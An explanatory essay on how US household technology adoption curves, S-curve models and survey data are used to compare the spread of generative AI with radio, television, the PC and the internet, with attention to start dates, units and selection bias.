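# Household technology adoption curves as a guide to how fast AI spreads

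## What the household adoption chart shows

Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* is a line chart that runs by calendar year from 1860 to 2019, with a separate line for each technology. Readers can choose from 45 technologies, including electric power, the landline telephone, radio, television, the computer, the internet and the smartphone, but AI is not one of them.

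In 1900, fewer than one American family in ten had electricity or a telephone, according to *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph*, an article about a similar chart. The telephone was invented in 1876, but landlines didn't reach 80% of households until the 1960s, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief history of technology* (2018). By 1980, radio was in 99% of homes and television in 97.9%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). The share of households with a computer rose from 8.2% in 1984 to 51.0% in 2000, and the share with internet access at home rose from 18.0% in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000, as Newburger reported in *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (2001). By the end of 2019, smartphone adoption was close to 85% among urban and suburban users, according to Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019).

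On the chart, the lines for older technologies rise gradually, while many of the newer ones are almost vertical. Tech Brew counted 66 years for the phone to go from around 10% to 90% of households, and 19 years for colour television. The World Economic Forum noted that tablet computers went from almost nothing to 50% in about five years. It attributed the difference in speed partly to infrastructure, because water pipes, cable lines and telephone wires took most of a century to install and newer devices need less of that work. If each generation of technology reached the public faster than the last, AI should spread faster still.

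### Where the numbers come from

Horace Dediu, a technology analyst who writes at the site Asymco, had put together a similar dataset earlier. Our World in Data traced his sources, built its own version from them, and published it as *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)*. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled a cross-country record of technology adoption. *The CHAT Dataset* documents an extension of their data that covers more than 100 technologies in more than 150 countries since 1800. The household chart covers one country and also draws on many other sources, including a 1942 article on transport and building cycles, Stanley Lebergott's histories of American consumption, a study of household appliances by Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues, Nielsen's television audience figures, census data and surveys by the Pew Research Center.

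Nicholas Felton drew a chart for the *New York Times* in February 2008 to accompany an opinion article, *You Are What You Spend*. In it, Cox and Alm (2008) argued that the gap between rich and poor Americans looks much smaller in what they consume than in what they earn. The chart supported this argument by showing goods that began as luxuries and ended up in most homes. Cox and Alm attributed the spread to rising wages and falling prices. At the average wage, a video recorder cost 365 hours of work in 1972 and two hours by 2008. The chart was titled "Consumption Spreads Faster Today", according to the blog post *Tracking the Spread of Technology* on The Frailest Thing, so these curves were used to claim that adoption was accelerating well before anyone applied them to AI.

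The chart compiles data from different sources, so it has some inconsistencies and gaps. For dishwashers, dryers, freezers, microwaves, refrigerators and washers, Our World in Data used census figures for 1992 to 2011 and the Greenwood study for earlier years. Some technologies appear twice under slightly different names, such as "washer" and "washing machine", or "computer" and "microcomputer". Before 1901 the data cover only four years (1860, 1880, 1890 and 1900), so the earliest parts of the chart are lines drawn between a few points.

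Long official series also have inconsistencies. In the U.S. Census Bureau table, the share of households with a telephone falls from 98.0% in 1979 to 93.0% in 1980. A change in the method of counting seems a more plausible explanation than millions of households giving up their telephones in a year. These problems don't change the broad picture, but a kink of a few points, or a small difference in slope between two lines, may come from the record-keeping.

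Our World in Data last revised the figures in July 2019. It updated the accompanying descriptions in August 2026, but the curves stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

### Access, adoption and use

The title of the chart refers to households "using" technologies. In its own introduction to the chart, Our World in Data is more careful and describes the vertical axis as the percentage of households "with access or adoption", leaving the exact definitions to the source notes. Those definitions vary a good deal from line to line:

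| Curve | What the percentage counts | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | US households with electric power | Connection |
| Internet | US households with access to the internet | Connection |
| Radio | US households that own a radio | Ownership |
| Smartphone usage | US adults who own a smartphone | Ownership, by person |
| Social media usage | US adults who use at least one social media site | Reported use, by person |
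| Podcasting | Americans aged 12 or older who have ever listened to a podcast | Reported use, at any time in the past |
| Automatic transmission | Share of car output | Production |

The "smartphone usage" curve counts everyone who owns a smartphone, however little they use it. The podcast curve counts anyone who has ever listened to one, even once, years ago. The unit also changes partway through the century, from the household to the individual. A family of five with one radio counts as having adopted radio, but if only one adult in that family has a smartphone, the other adults count as non-adopters.

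Four terms distinguish these measures. Access means that people can use a technology, because it is connected, on sale or free to open, whether or not they do. Adoption is the decision of a person, household or firm to use it, and in data it usually means the share that owns the technology or reports using it. Intensity of use is how often, how long and for what purposes adopters use it. Diffusion is the wider social process in which adoption and intensity of use both rise, and habits and organisations adapt.

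When an electrician wires a house in the 1920s, the family gains access to electricity. Adoption comes when they put bulbs in the sockets and start paying for current. For years their intensity of use is low, because they only burn a few lamps in the evening. Diffusion comes later, as they and their neighbours buy refrigerators and washing machines, laundry takes less time and the iceman loses his customers. On the electric power curve, this house moves from "no" to "yes" at the very beginning, and none of the later changes can move the line again. In 1930, most American homes already had electricity, but *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph* shows fewer than 10% of families owning a refrigerator or a clothes washer.

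In 1984, when 8% of households owned a computer, 59% of the adults who said they used one at home were still learning how, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. They mostly used it for word processing, video games and work.

Adoption and intensity of use can even move in opposite directions. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2018, replication data) compared rich and poor countries over two centuries. The delay before new technologies arrived in poor countries shrank towards the delay in rich ones, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used those technologies once they had them.

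### The S-curve

Many of the lines start flat, climb quickly and level off near a ceiling. This path is an S-curve, and the usual formula for it is the logistic function:

share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t is the year, t₀ is the year the share passes 50%, and r sets how steep the curve is. The formula assumes that growth in any year is proportional to the share who have adopted multiplied by the share who have not. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters for others to copy, and it slows again near the end because few people are left to persuade. It is fastest at the midpoint, where the share rises at a rate of r/4 a year.

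The value of r determines how long adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90%. By the formula, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters equals exp(r(t − t₀)). At a share of 10% that ratio is 1/9, so t is t₀ − ln(9)/r. At 90% the ratio is 9, so t is t₀ + ln(9)/r. The climb therefore takes 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.39/r years. Colour television's 19 years correspond to an r of about 0.23, and the telephone's 66 years to about 0.067. At the midpoint of its curve, colour television gains almost six percentage points a year and the telephone less than two.

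A logistic curve through Newburger's figures for home computers in 1984 and 2000 has a growth rate, r, of about 0.15. It comes within four percentage points of the census figures for 1989, 1993, 1997 and 1998. Extended further, the curve predicts that 91% of households would have a computer in 2015 and 92% in 2016. One U.S. Census Bureau survey found 79% in 2015, while a different survey by the same bureau found 89% in 2016. The forecast was therefore rather poor judged by the first survey and quite good judged by the second.

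Dediu also used a logistic curve, to fill in the early years of US smartphone adoption in Asymco's *The Innovator's Stopwatch, Part 1* (2014). He started from two data points: 2% of US mobile users owned a smartphone in March 2005, and about 73% did at the end of October 2014. Those values imply an r of about 0.5 and a climb from 10% to 90% in a little under nine years, at least among people who already had a mobile phone. Dediu explains the slope as a balance between existing infrastructure and network effects, which speed adoption up, and regulation, missing infrastructure, lack of finance or ignorance of the benefits, which slow it down.

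He also wrote that universal adoption is certain once a technology serves a clear need, which is too strong a claim. Real adoption curves can turn down, unlike a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The Frailest Thing pointed to dips in the telephone, electricity and car curves, most pronounced in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* allows for a further phase, obsolescence, in which something more efficient replaces the technology.

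*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), a study of about 115 technologies in over 150 countries, shows a deeper limit of adoption curves. The S-shape comes from counting only whether people have a technology. When the measure also includes how intensively they use it, its spread no longer follows a logistic path.

The formula separates how fast a technology spreads from how early it spreads, which are easy to confuse on a crowded chart. A larger r makes the curve steeper, while an earlier t₀ shifts it to the left without changing its shape. With an r of 0.2, a technology takes 22 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, whether the climb begins in 1920 or 2000.

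Headlines about adoption often use another measure, the threshold time, which is the number of years from a technology's start date to a given share, such as 10% or 50%. It depends on r, but also on how long the technology sat near zero before the climb and on the year chosen as the start. *America's Communication Identity, Visualized*, a student project by Hiser built on the Our World in Data series, compares radio with the smartphone. Radio adoption climbed about as steeply in the late 1920s as smartphone adoption did in the early 2010s, but five years after introduction the smartphone had reached a larger share of households. Hiser counted from Apple's first iPhone in 2007. IBM had invented a smartphone in 1994–95, and counting from then would put the smartphone's five-year figure close to zero and radio ahead, since even in March 2005 only 2% of mobile users had a smartphone, by Asymco's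 count.

### From the chart to AI

The argument that AI will spread faster than anything before it rests on three premises, and the chart supplies at most the first.

1. Adoption has sped up. Later technologies must have climbed more steeply, or reached a given share sooner after a fairly chosen start date, and they must have done so as a general pattern. A comparison of the telephone with the tablet is a striking pair of lines, but it is only a pair.

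2. AI can be measured on the same axes. Someone has to choose a start date for AI, a unit (household, adult or worker) and a rule for what counts as using it. A family bought a radio or did not. Surveys of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request, have to decide what to do with a person who tried a free chatbot once.

3. The share of adopters tracks diffusion. People who cite the chart are seldom interested in ownership for its own sake. They want to know how soon AI will change work and daily life, and for that a rising line has to mean more than it did for the house with electric lamps and nothing else plugged in.

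## Whether adoption has sped up, and what the trend predicts for AI

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, cited adoption times as evidence of accelerating technical change years before anyone applied them to chatbots. His graph "Mass Use of Inventions" plots how many years each invention took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took half a century and the Web took seven years, according to Kurzweil (2006).

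The graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means that adoption times shrink by the same percentage each year. Kurzweil considered the graph a proper basis for forecasting. When a blogger mocked another of his charts by extending it until major inventions arrived a week apart, Kurzweil replied by email that one should extend a chart with an ordinary time axis, like his chart of adoption times, and only after showing that the trend won't level off. His reply appears in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005).

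The writer Kevin Kelly expected technologies to become more specialised, so that most of them would never reach most people. *On Measuring Technology Diffusion Rates* (Technology Liberation Front, 2009) quotes a passage in which he extends the trend toward faster adoption in a straight line and reaches the absurd result that, by 2100, everyone alive would adopt a personal teleporter in the year it launched.

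The Economist charted Kurzweil's data in March 2014, and the Pew Research Center republished the chart the same month. In *Chart of the Week*, DeSilver (2014) said the chart showed ever faster adoption. He also reported Kurzweil's forecast that human and machine intelligence will merge around 2045, but added that not everyone would go that far.

Wagener (2025), in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for the technology trade association CCIA, claims that Americans have adopted each general-purpose technology faster than the last. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The sequence runs from electricity through the car, the internet and the smartphone to generative AI, which reached 60% of US adults less than 2.7 years after ChatGPT's release.

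Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, written for the company that makes the chatbot Claude, call AI's adoption speed unprecedented and say the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Both comparisons with earlier technologies could be right even if adoption in general had never sped up. Only Wagener treats AI as the next point on a long trend.

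### Epoch AI's forecast

In *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), the research group Epoch AI used the data behind Felton's newspaper chart to work out how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of US households. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the times for each threshold to see how they had changed for later technologies.

The time technologies took to reach 70% adoption fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. The time to reach 10% trended slightly upwards, and the trend was flat when Epoch included the technologies that hadn't reached 70%.

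Epoch extended the lines to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and compared them with its own estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users in the US:

| Share reached | Forecast for a technology introduced in 2022 | Date this implies | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 years | Late 2030 | Just under 2 years |
| 30% | About 10.5 years | Mid-2033 | About 2.5 years |
| 50% | About 12 years | Late 2034 | Not reached when Epoch wrote |
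| 70% | About 13 years | Late 2035 | Not reached when Epoch wrote |

The estimates in the last column are rough because Epoch combined ChatGPT's reported worldwide users with the American share of visits to its website, and compared individuals with households. But ChatGPT reached 10% in about a quarter of the predicted time, and only a very large error could explain the difference. Counting households would probably make ChatGPT look even faster, since a household needs only one user to count as an adopter.

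The choice of start date doesn't explain the gap either. The fitted lines imply that adoption takes 2.5 years to rise from 10% to 30%, whatever the start date, but ChatGPT went from 10% to 30% in about six months.

In November 2022, this trend would have implied that AI would spread slowly, with a tenth of Americans using it by the end of 2030. AI's early speed is therefore hard to count as support for the trend. Epoch's fit shows no acceleration at the 10% threshold, where people first compared AI with older technologies. The acceleration is clearest at 70%, and the forecast for that threshold runs to 2035.

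The straight-line trends can't continue for long. If the time to reach 70% of homes keeps falling by 23 years a century while the time to reach 10% stays at about eight years, the two times will be equal around 2040. After that, the trends would imply that a technology reaches 70% of homes before it reaches 10%, which is impossible.

Forecasting is easier once adoption is well under way. Asymco's *When will smartphones reach saturation in the US* (2012) compared smartphones with older household technologies and predicted that they would reach saturation, at above 80% of individuals, between 2017 and 2019. Wagener's figures show that nearly 80% of US adults owned a smartphone within a decade of the first iPhone, so the forecast was about right.

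### Start dates and missing technologies

Much of the apparent acceleration depends on when the counting starts. The news site Vox reused Kurzweil's figures in 2014, and a rebuttal, Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up*, pointed out that they mixed two kinds of start date. The figures counted radio from an early experiment in 1897 and television from a public demonstration in 1926, but counted the mobile phone from 1983 and the internet from 1991, around the time ordinary people could get them. By the rule used for television, the internet began in 1969, with the first message between two computers on its predecessor, the Arpanet, and Kurzweil's seven years for the Web would become roughly 29 for the internet. When Gizmodo redrew the graph with more consistent dates, the steady acceleration disappeared.

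Wagener's ranking has the same weakness. Wagener dates electricity from Edison's first power station in 1882, but the car from Ford's mass-market Model T in 1908. By 1929, nearly 60% of households had a car, according to Wagener, and 68% had electricity, according to Gizmodo. If the car is instead dated from its invention in 1885, the two technologies took about equally long to reach these levels.

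Epoch reasonably defends its comparison by noting that starting from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would add only two years to ChatGPT's adoption time.

Selection bias is harder to deal with, because adoption charts mostly contain successes. In a 2012 discussion of Felton's chart on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, one reader asked where the hula hoop was. Another noted that a technology spreading slowly today, as the stove did between 1900 and 1915, wouldn't seem worth plotting. But some of the missing products spread quickly. The electric carving knife, invented in 1964, was in about a third of US households by 1971, according to Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024), and then people abandoned it.

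A more specific problem with Epoch's fit is that it includes only technologies that had reached 70% of households in data ending in 2005. A technology from 1900 had a century to reach that level, while one from 1980 had 25 years, so the rule excluded slow recent technologies. It also excluded the internet, which had not reached 70% by the end of the data. This rule would make later technologies appear to reach 70% faster even if nothing had changed, and would have less effect at 10%, which is roughly the pattern Epoch found.

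Epoch acknowledges the selection bias and says it doesn't substantially change the conclusions. But the check it describes, putting the excluded technologies back, applies to the 10% line, where the bias should matter least.

Epoch also concedes that notable consumer electronics may be the wrong technologies to compare with ChatGPT. It responds that ChatGPT also reached 100 million users faster than nearly all recent apps. This supports the claim that AI spread quickly, but it doesn't make the household trend a better way to predict that spread.

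### Fast products of the past

The Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012) avoids start dates by measuring the time from 10% to 50% of households:

| Technology | Reached 10% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1914 | 32 |
| Radio | 1920s | 5 |
| Washing machine | 1930 | 34 |
| Air conditioning | 1957 | 16 |
| Dishwasher | 1963 | 33 |
| Colour television | 1966 | 6 |
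| Microwave | 1980 | 5 |
| Video recorder | 1985 | 2 |
| Computer | 1985 | 11 |
| Mobile phone | 1994 | 6 |
| Internet | 1994 | 7 |

Radio spread faster in the 1920s than the internet did in the 1990s, and the video recorder spread faster than everything that came after it. The main change is that the later rows have no very slow climbs. Observational Epidemiology (2012), a statistics blog, attributes much of the apparent acceleration to this change in the mix of products, because large appliances have always spread slowly and the newer products are mostly small. The Depression and the Second World War also held back household purchases between 1930 and 1945. Radio could hardly spread beyond homes with electricity, but by the blog's estimate it reached almost all of those homes in about a decade.

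Michael DeGusta made a similar comparison for *MIT Technology Review* in 2012, when smartphones looked like the fastest-spreading technology ever (reposted in Low, 2012, *Are Smart Phones the Fastest Spreading Technology in Human History?*). Smartphones had gone from 5% to 40% adoption in about four years. Among the technologies he compared, only television had moved into the mainstream as quickly, between 1950 and 1953.

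Smartphones took about eight years to reach 10%, longer than radio, but only two and a half more to reach 40%, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift*. The slow start fits Epoch's finding that early uptake hasn't sped up. Tablets were an exception, with 11% of US households owning one 18 months after the first iPad went on sale. ChatGPT may therefore not have been the fastest to reach 10%, although owning a tablet is different from using a chatbot weekly.

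### Evidence that adoption did speed up

The best evidence that adoption has sped up comes from marketing research. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) covers 31 electrical products in American homes between 1923 and 1996. It measures speed by the slope of the logistic curve, which doesn't depend on a start date. It also estimates a separate ceiling for each product, so dishwashers don't count as slow to spread merely because many homes never get one.

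Adoption speed rose by about 2% a year. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 needed an estimated 13.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, while one that reached 5% in 1980 needed 6.9. If that trend had continued, a product that reached 5% in 2022 would need about three years. For a product that everyone eventually adopts, going from 10% to 30% would take about eleven months. That is much closer to ChatGPT's six months than to Epoch's 2.5 years, so the prediction for AI depends heavily on which measure of speed one extrapolates.

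But Van den Bulte also found that rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the changing kinds of product explained almost all the differences in adoption speed, leaving no separate trend over time. Extending the 2% a year to AI therefore assumes that these causes kept operating at the same rate and that they apply to AI.

Research across countries also finds acceleration, though it measures adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. It estimates that the lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed estimates, which average seven years for 3G mobile networks and two for 4G,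 the only technologies in the sample invented after 2000.

A shorter lag means people can get a technology sooner, but they may not take it up faster once it arrives, so the WIPO result is compatible with Epoch's flat line at 10%. Lags also fell more slowly in rich countries, by 0.7% for each later year of invention, compared with 1.2% in developing countries. In rich countries, the year of invention accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in lags.

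For technologies invented after 1990, the overall decline rises to 5.7% a year. This figure comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of the same technology. It measures access, since the data count people within reach of a network whether or not they own a phone. Access to generative AI does seem to continue the trend. Fink and colleagues note that the United States' share of worldwide traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to around 25% a month later.

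### Why newer products spread faster, and whether AI shares the causes

The usual explanation, which the World Economic Forum also gives, is that newer products run on networks and devices people already have. The first mobile phone owners could call anyone with a landline, whereas the first telephone subscribers had few people to call. Appel and colleagues also attribute AI's speed to existing digital infrastructure, which companies can use to deliver it, along with its usefulness and ease of use.

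This cause applies well to chatbots, which need only a phone or computer with an internet connection. It may also explain why Epoch's forecast, which was based mostly on equipment that households had to buy or have connected, was so far off. ChatGPT was already six years ahead of the forecast when it reached 10% adoption, and about eight years ahead at 30%.

Van den Bulte's results suggest why the advantage would come early. Radio, television and mobile phones all required large investments in infrastructure, yet they spread faster than other products once 5% of households had them. Missing infrastructure seems to delay the start of adoption more than it slows adoption afterward. The WIPO estimates show that this kind of advantage depends on the product rather than the period. Solar power and electric cars are fairly recent inventions that need their own equipment, and their average lags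 are 56 and 37 years.

Purchasing power is probably less relevant to AI. Higher incomes helped families buy refrigerators and televisions sooner, but ChatGPT was free to try. News of inventions also travels faster than it did a century ago, which should speed up adoption, but Reaction Wheel argues that little further gain is possible because communication is already nearly instantaneous. If so, the trend toward faster adoption would level off, and Kurzweil's condition for extending it would not be met.

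Reaction Wheel puts more weight on the features of each product, following the sociologist Everett Rogers. People adopt a product sooner if it is clearly better than the alternative, fits their habits, is simple to use, is easy to try and has visible benefits. ChatGPT did well on all five. The personal computer was expensive and confusing, and it took 15 years to spread from 25% to 75% of households, compared with six years for radio and five for television. Rogers attributed 49–87% of the variation in adoption speed to such features, though Reaction Wheel found no independent confirmation of that range.

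On this account, adoption speeds up and slows down in waves. The first products of a new technology spread slowly while people build the infrastructure and learn what the technology is for, and later products benefit from that work. Adoption of electrical goods sped up over the twentieth century, but computers spread slowly at first. A chatbot opened in a web browser looks like a late product of the computing wave, so it should spread quickly. AI that requires new equipment or new ways of working would be closer to the start of a wave, so the personal computer is a better precedent for it.

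Rogers found that adoption slows as more people take part in the decision, unless an authority orders it. One person can try a chatbot in a minute, but a company that wants to build AI into its work may first have to reorganise its data and procedures, which Appel and colleagues identify as a possible bottleneck.

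## Measuring AI on the same scale as computers and the internet

To compare AI adoption with the adoption of older technologies, researchers need to measure both in the same way. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) did this in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by asking Americans about generative AI with questions modelled on old census questions about computers.

The original questions about computers and the internet came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey that produces the US unemployment rate. In October 1984, it first included questions on whether people directly used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. The Census Bureau repeated these questions five times up to 2003, and in 2001 it added one about using the internet at any location.

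Bick and colleagues put their version into the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that copies the structure of the government survey. They collected over 10,000 responses in August and November 2024. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI that included ChatGPT as an example. Those who had heard of generative AI then answered questions such as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the team kept the original question order and swapped in the new technology to compare adoption speeds directly.

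The match isn't exact. The old question about computers "at home" became one about AI use outside work, since people also use chatbots on their phones. The RPS draws on a commercial panel of volunteers, and the researchers weight the answers to resemble the working-age population. People who take online surveys may also be keener on AI, and weighting can't fully correct for that. As a check, they put the same questions to a different online panel in December 2024 and found 40.7% using AI, against 39.6% in the RPS.

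### AI against the personal computer

The authors counted years from the first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981 for computers and ChatGPT in 2022 for generative AI. Their first full results compare AI at two years old with the PC at three:

| Share using the technology | Generative AI, late 2024 | Computers, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, for their job | 27% | 25% |
| Adults, outside work (for computers, at home) | 34% | 5% |
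| Adults, anywhere | 40% | 20% |

AI adoption at work was about level with the PC's, and nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. AI was also ahead of the internet. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary of the August results by the same authors, says the internet took about five years to reach a similar share of people and the PC took about twelve.

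Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason, since ChatGPT was free to try, while a computer was expensive and the internet required a modem and a subscription. The table fits this explanation. Employers usually paid for computers at work, so price mattered most to people buying their own, and AI's lead was largest outside work. Bick and colleagues add that equal adoption at work doesn't imply equal benefits. An employer who bought a computer in 1984 presumably expected a large benefit from it, while a worker may use a chatbot even if it helps only a little.

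The comparison with the internet is weaker than the one with the PC. The census question on internet use dates only from 2001, six years after the internet line on the graph begins. The earlier figures are estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, which combine subscriber data from regulators and service providers and cover people of all ages. They therefore measure something closer to access than to reported use.

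### The revised and updated figures

Bick and colleagues later raised their estimate for late 2024. Their June 2025 draft still reported that nearly 40% of adults used generative AI. The October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put the figure at 45%, and the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week at 27%, up from 23%. *Management Science* published the paper in 2026 with the same 45%. The published abstract describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's, whereas earlier versions called it equally fast.

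Two data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, now provide quarterly figures. The latest wave, from August 2026, is on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

| Quarter | Adults using AI for any purpose | Workers using AI for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
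| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

The first row gives revised figures for the August 2024 survey wave. The original figures were about five points lower, at 39.4% for all adults and 28.1% for workers. Mixing original and revised figures would overstate growth. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported a rise of ten points in twelve months, to 54.6%, but measuring from the original 39.4% would give a rise of fifteen.

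The fall in the last row is harder to interpret. Use at work dropped by 4.7 points in one quarter, the largest change in the series in either direction. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports a total of nearly 14,000 workers across four waves, which suggests about 3,500 in each recent wave. In simple random samples of that size, chance would seldom move the result by more than about two and a half points between waves. Weighting and the volunteer panel add error, so an unusual group of respondents could still explain the drop. A regular summer dip seems unlikely, because use at work rose between the second and third quarters of 2025. One wave isn't enough to tell whether adoption at work has stalled.

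### Choosing a start date

AI adoption looks very fast when measured from 2022, so the reasons for choosing that year matter. The St. Louis Fed bases its start dates for computers and AI on sales. The IBM PC sold more than a million units, and ChatGPT was the first generative AI model that would go on to sell a million subscriptions. For the internet, the St. Louis Fed chose April 1995, when the network's American backbone left government control and could carry commercial traffic without restriction. It also says it based the dates partly on ChatGPT's answers when asked for the first mass-market product of each technology.

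Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, were already on sale in 1977. Counting from that year would make PC adoption look even slower. But those machines mostly appealed to enthusiasts, and if they count as the start of PC adoption, the start of AI adoption should arguably be set before ChatGPT too.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, divide the early history of each technology into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard, and count from the first usable product. For computers, this means the 1977 machines, and for AI, it means GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. On this count, AI use at work reached 45% in year seven. Internet use, counted from 1995, reached 42% in year six, and PC use took sixteen years to reach 46%.

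Their three stages also allow a comparison of the PC and AI from matching points:

| Counting from | PC: years to 46% of workers (1993) | AI: years to 45% of workers (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough: the microprocessor (1971), the image-recognition system AlexNet (2012) | 22 | 13.5 |
| First usable product: the 1977 computers, GPT-2 (2019) | 16 | 7 |
| Mass standard: the IBM PC (1981), ChatGPT (2022) | 12 | 3.5 |

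AI arrives eight or nine years sooner than the PC in every row. The lead barely changes because both technologies took about six years to go from breakthrough to first product and about four more to reach the mass standard. But the ratio of AI's adoption time to the PC's depends heavily on the starting point. According to Harvard University's tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took. That is right when counting from ChatGPT, but AI took a little under half the time counting from GPT-2 and a little over 60% counting from AlexNet.

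AI's ranking against the internet is less certain. Esposito and Zhang moved AI's start almost four years earlier but left the internet's at 1995, the year Bick and colleagues use for its mass-market launch. People were using the internet well before then. Counted from 1991, the year in Kurzweil's figures, the internet took ten years to reach 42% of workers, and AI would again be ahead, even counted from GPT-2.

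GPT-2 is also a doubtful equivalent of the internet in 1995, or even of the Apple II in 1977. A family could buy an Apple II, while GPT-2 was a research model that few people outside the field ever ran. ChatGPT is a better starting point for measuring how quickly the public adopted generative AI once it was easy to get. The earlier dates are more useful for measuring how long a working technology takes to reach many people, including the years of development when the public had little to adopt.

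### Counting people or households

The RPS counts individuals. Counting households, as most of the older curves do, would probably raise AI's share, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the increase.

Suppose 45% of adults use AI and each adult's use is independent of everyone else's. The chance that neither adult in a two-adult household uses it is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. About 70% of these households would therefore contain at least one user, even though 45% of adults use AI.

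In practice, couples aren't independent. Partners tend to be close in age and education, and both are related to AI use, which Bick and colleagues found to be more common among younger and better-educated workers. One partner may also introduce the other to it. Users then cluster in the same homes, and more homes have none. If p is the share of adults who use AI and ρ is the correlation between partners, the share of two-adult households with a user is:

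1 − (1 − p)² − ρp(1 − p)

If p is 45% and the correlation is 0.5, the household share is about 57%. If partners always made the same choice, the correlation would be 1 and the household share would fall to 45%, the same as for individuals. If p is 61.8%, the share of adults recorded in the second quarter of 2026, the household share is between 62% and 85%, depending on the correlation. The figure for all American households would probably be lower, because many contain only one adult and the RPS leaves out everyone over 64.

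Neither households nor individuals are the right unit for every technology. A television serves the whole family, so household ownership is a fair guide to how many people can watch. One person's use of a chatbot does much less for the others in the house. Counting individuals therefore describes AI adoption better, although household counts are more consistent with the older curves.

Many comparisons mix individual use with household ownership. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) compares the 64% of adults who had used AI in the past month with television ownership, and concludes that AI spread about twice as fast. Verasight dates 65% television ownership to late 1950, which looks several years too early, since by DeGusta's count television was only entering the mainstream between 1950 and 1953. A later date for television would increase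 AI's lead, as would counting AI by household. AI probably did spread faster than television, but "twice as fast" is not a reliable measurement.

Esposito and Zhang's comparison of home adoption has a similar problem. They compare the 39–45% of adults using AI at years five and six with the share of households that had internet access at year five, a PC at year 22 and electric service at year 26. The two AI figures look like the original and revised estimates for late 2024 rather than growth from one year to the next. In the revised series, more than half of adults were using AI by mid-2025. For both reasons, the comparison understates AI's speed.

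### How steep the climb has been

The logistic growth rate, r, does not depend on the choice of start date, and adoption figures for workers are available for all three technologies. It can be estimated from two points as the change in the natural logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, divided by the years between the points. For AI, that ratio rose from 0.49 (0.33/0.67) to 0.82 (0.45/0.55) in 1.75 years. Its logarithm therefore rose by 0.51, which gives an r of 0.29 a year.

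| Technology at work | Shares of workers | Years between | r per year | Implied climb from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 33% (August 2024) to 45% (May 2026) | 1.75 | 0.29 | 15 years |
| Internet | 16% (1997) to 42% (2001) | 4 | 0.33 | 13 years |
| PC | 25% (1984) to 46% (1993) | 9 | 0.10 | 42 years |

This illustration uses only two data points for each technology and assumes a ceiling of 100%. On these figures, AI has been spreading through the workforce at about the internet's pace and almost three times as fast as the PC.

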